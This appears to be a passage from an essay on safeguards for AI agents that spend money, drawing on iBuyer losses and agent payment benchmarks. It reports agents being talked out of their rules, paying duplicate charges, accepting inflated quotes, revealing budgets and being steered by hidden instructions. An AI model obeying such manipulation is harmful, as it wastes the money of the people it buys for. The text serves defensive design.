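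The plausible loss should be calculated from an error that all the houses share. If the errors on 125 houses were independent, with a standard deviation of $20,000 each, the total would typically be off by only about $220,000. A shared error of $8,000 per house doesn't average out, so it would cost $1 million.

Suppose Zillow had applied such a cap in the third quarter of 2021, limiting its stock to about 4,200 homes, twice the number it had sold in the previous quarter. It could then have bought about 4,100 homes during the third quarter instead of 9,680. At the same write-down per home, it would have written off about $130 million instead of $304 million. The multiple of two is arbitrary, and a good limit is easy to pick with hindsight, but Zillow could have applied the cap without knowing whether its forecasts, its managers or its sellers were causing the losses.

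An agent's first purchases from a new seller should be small, and its orders should grow only as it learns what the earlier ones were worth. A dishonest seller has more reason to cheat on a large order, so a good record on ten $50 orders is weak evidence that the seller will be honest on a $5,000 one.

When an alarm suggests that conditions have changed, the agent can cut back first and stop only if the evidence grows stronger. In the earlier betting test, the gambler's money took about 65 offers to reach $1,000 after a real change, but only about 28 to reach $20. The company could halve its purchases at $20, where up to one test in 20 might give a false alarm, and stop at $1,000.

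The stop has to apply to the people and programs that have sales targets. In Anthropic's second shop experiment, the chief executive agent set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and banned prices with a margin under 50%. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds, which gave up the whole sale price, tripled, and store credits, which did the same, doubled. A limit on total losses would have covered discounts, refunds and credits. Only someone who isn't judged on volume should be able to restart purchases, because a target like Zillow's 5,000 homes a month can become a reason to ignore the warning.

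### Rules for an AI agent that can pay

People can talk an AI agent out of its own rules, as they did when Anthropic's shopkeeping agent brought back discount codes. Limits therefore belong in ordinary code that the agent cannot change and that runs after it decides but before it pays.

| Check | Who performs it | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the quote with a recent price from a source the seller doesn't control | Code | Outdated prices and overcharging |
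| Look for an earlier payment for the same item | Code | Repeat charges |
| Keep unresolved purchases under a cap, in total and per seller | Code | Many copies of one mistake |
| Read the description, reviews and contract | The model, which can reject a purchase but not override the code | Hidden flaws and bad terms |
| Approve a seller's first large order, or anything nonrefundable | A person | Single mistakes that are expensive to learn from |
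| Raise a cap or restart after a stop | A person without a sales target | Pressure to keep buying |

The first two checks would have prevented most of the cheating in *Agent Money Benchmark*. When simulated sellers demanded a second payment for data the agents had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. They also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the listed price. These two failures accounted for 112 of the 141 times a seller's trap worked. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it faced, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Chen and colleagues, whose company runs the gateway the agents used, recommend checking receipts and prices before payment. The sellers were manipulating the price here, so this isn't adverse selection. Comparing a quote with the seller's list price also doesn't help if the list price is too high, which is why the table calls for an independent source.

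The code should also withhold the highest acceptable price from the agent where possible, because an agent that knows its budget may reveal it, as many did in Zhu and colleagues' simulated negotiations.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by software, puts some of these checks outside the model. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets a user either approve a finished purchase or sign a mandate, a set of constraints within which the agent can buy on its own. The merchant and the payment provider must verify the purchase against the mandate in deterministic code. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. An agent can present a mandate again only after receiving a rejection, so it can't use one approval for several purchases. Developers can add their own constraints, which could presumably require a recent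 price from an independent source.

These checks establish that the user authorised a purchase, but not that it was worth the money. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) points out that neither AP2 nor a rival protocol from OpenAI and Stripe specifies whether the product matches its description, or what a person needs to see before approving it. The paper also cites a security analysis by Debi and colleagues, which found that hidden instructions can influence an agent before anyone signs the mandate. The protocol then carries out the wrong purchase as authorised. If there is a dispute, the signed records show what each party saw, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), but they are little help to a buyer whose purchase met every constraint.

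Companies have mostly added spending limits and approvals. In October 2026, Walmart announced profiles that let customers set limits and require approval before an agent completes a purchase (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*). The payments processor FIS wants agents to have their own virtual cards, with spending limits and lists of permitted merchants. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol, includes daily, weekly and monthly budgets, an emergency freeze, and a biometric check before anyone can raise a budget.

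A spending limit caps the size of a loss, but it doesn't stop the agent from overpaying. If a user set a $500 limit when a laptop cost $500, and it now costs $400, the limit is as outdated as the agent's memory, and a $450 quote will pass. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) describes an advertising agent that must pause before a $25,000 purchase because its limit is $20,000. A seller who learns the limit can ask for $19,900 or split the order in two. A threshold based on the gap between the quote and an independent price, and on the total spent with each seller, is harder to get around.

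OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, asks the user to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet*, argues that this safeguard won't last, because an agent that needs approval each time only speeds up checkout. Wagman, who founded an AI company, wants users to state in advance which trade-offs they accept and when the agent must ask, for example before buying anything nonrefundable. Wagman also wants rules on who pays when an agent stays within its budget but ignores the user's wishes, perhaps by charging whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply.

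Having a person approve the agent's purchases is worthwhile if it saves more money than the person's time costs. If each check takes two minutes and the person is paid $30 an hour, a check costs $1, so it must prevent a $50 overpayment more than once in 50 purchases. A person who sees only the agent's summary is unlikely to catch overpayments that often, so the approval screen should show when the agent last checked the price, where it looked, and how earlier purchases from the same seller turned out.

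### Do prompts and forced checks work?

It would be easier to tell the agent to bid more carefully. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested 20 changes of wording on four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three bidders competed for an item that each privately valued at a different amount between $0 and $49. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so the best strategy was to bid exactly one's own value.

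With the standard instructions, bids were off by an average of $3.20. Setting out what happens if a bid wins or loses, and explaining that the bid doesn't determine the price, cut this to $1.29. Asking the models to consider the worst case raised the share of written plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43%, but hardly improved their bids. Telling them to be risk-averse raised the average error to $4.71, because most of the models were already bidding too low. The improvements from the two most helpful prompts fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the 20 prompts tested.

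The auction's format had a more consistent effect. When the price rose in steps and the models only had to decide whether to stay in, GPT-4o's average underbid fell from $3.30 to $0.50. Merely describing a sealed bid as a rising price helped less reliably. In tests by Shah and colleagues, it cut GPT-4o's error from 11.8% to 6.2% but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 5.0% to 9.3%.

These experiments don't test the winner's curse, and their best prompts could make it worse by encouraging agents to bid their own estimates. That is correct when values are private, but it leads winners to overpay when the value is common. An operator is safer if code corrects the estimate for the winner's curse and sets the agent's maximum bid. The results also suggest judging an agent by its bids rather than by what it writes, since the models that wrote about the worst case did no better than before.

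Anthropic's shop provides some practical evidence for forced checks, although its models and tools improved at the same time. Requiring the agent to research each request first made its price quotes higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both became more realistic. The agent also could not pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase.

### What caution costs

Checks sometimes reject a deal that was worth making. In one task in *Agent Money Benchmark*, a seller demanded another $0.001 for a document the agent had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused and bought it from another seller for $0.010. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again and failed the task, but spent $0.009 less. Refusing makes sense only because a buyer known to pay twice will receive many more such demands.

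Delay also drives away customers who are paying for speed. In Buchak and colleagues' model, an iBuyer that took ten extra days to complete a purchase would have lost most of its market.

Offering less can even make purchases worse. In the main house example, a higher margin always raises the profit per purchase, because all owners accept the same discount. Now suppose that 90% of houses are sound and worth $400,000, and their owners will accept $388,000. The other 10% have a hidden flaw and are worth $360,000, and their owners will accept $350,000 because they have few other buyers. At $388,000 everyone sells, and the agent makes an average of $8,000 per house. If it cautiously cuts its offer to $385,000, only the owners of flawed houses sell, and it loses $25,000 on each one. It can profit again by offering between $350,000 and $360,000, but it will still buy only flawed houses.

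Kaz Nejatian, Opendoor's chief executive, believes something like this happened at Opendoor. The company had widened its margins, which it calls spreads, to manage risk in a volatile market, according to its *Shareholder Letter 2Q25* (2025). On the *OPEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Nejatian said the only owners who sell at a large spread are "people who know things that you don't know". The new management narrowed spreads and tightened inspections at the same time.

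Opendoor's results for the cautious period are poor. Its *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025) reports 1,169 homes bought in the third quarter, down from 3,504 a year earlier. Its profit on homes sold, after direct costs, fell from 3.8% of revenue to 2.2%. The share of its listed homes that had been on the market for more than 120 days rose from 23% to 51%, partly because the company was buying fewer homes and so had fewer new ones to list. In an earlier downturn, wide spreads had also made Opendoor's offers less attractive, so its advertisements brought in fewer sellers for the money, and it cut advertising from $200 million in 2022 to $75 million in 2023.

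By spring 2026, Opendoor (2026) reported that its purchase contracts had doubled in a quarter, that old stock had fallen from half to a tenth of its homes, and that its margin on resales was the highest in nearly two years. These results fit Nejatian's explanation, but better inspections or the season could also have produced them. Opendoor's *Shareholder Letter 1Q25* (2025) describes routinely narrowing spreads in winter, when the company expects prices to rise before resale. Offering randomly chosen owners the old spread, while keeping inspections the same, would have shown how much of the improvement came from better sellers.
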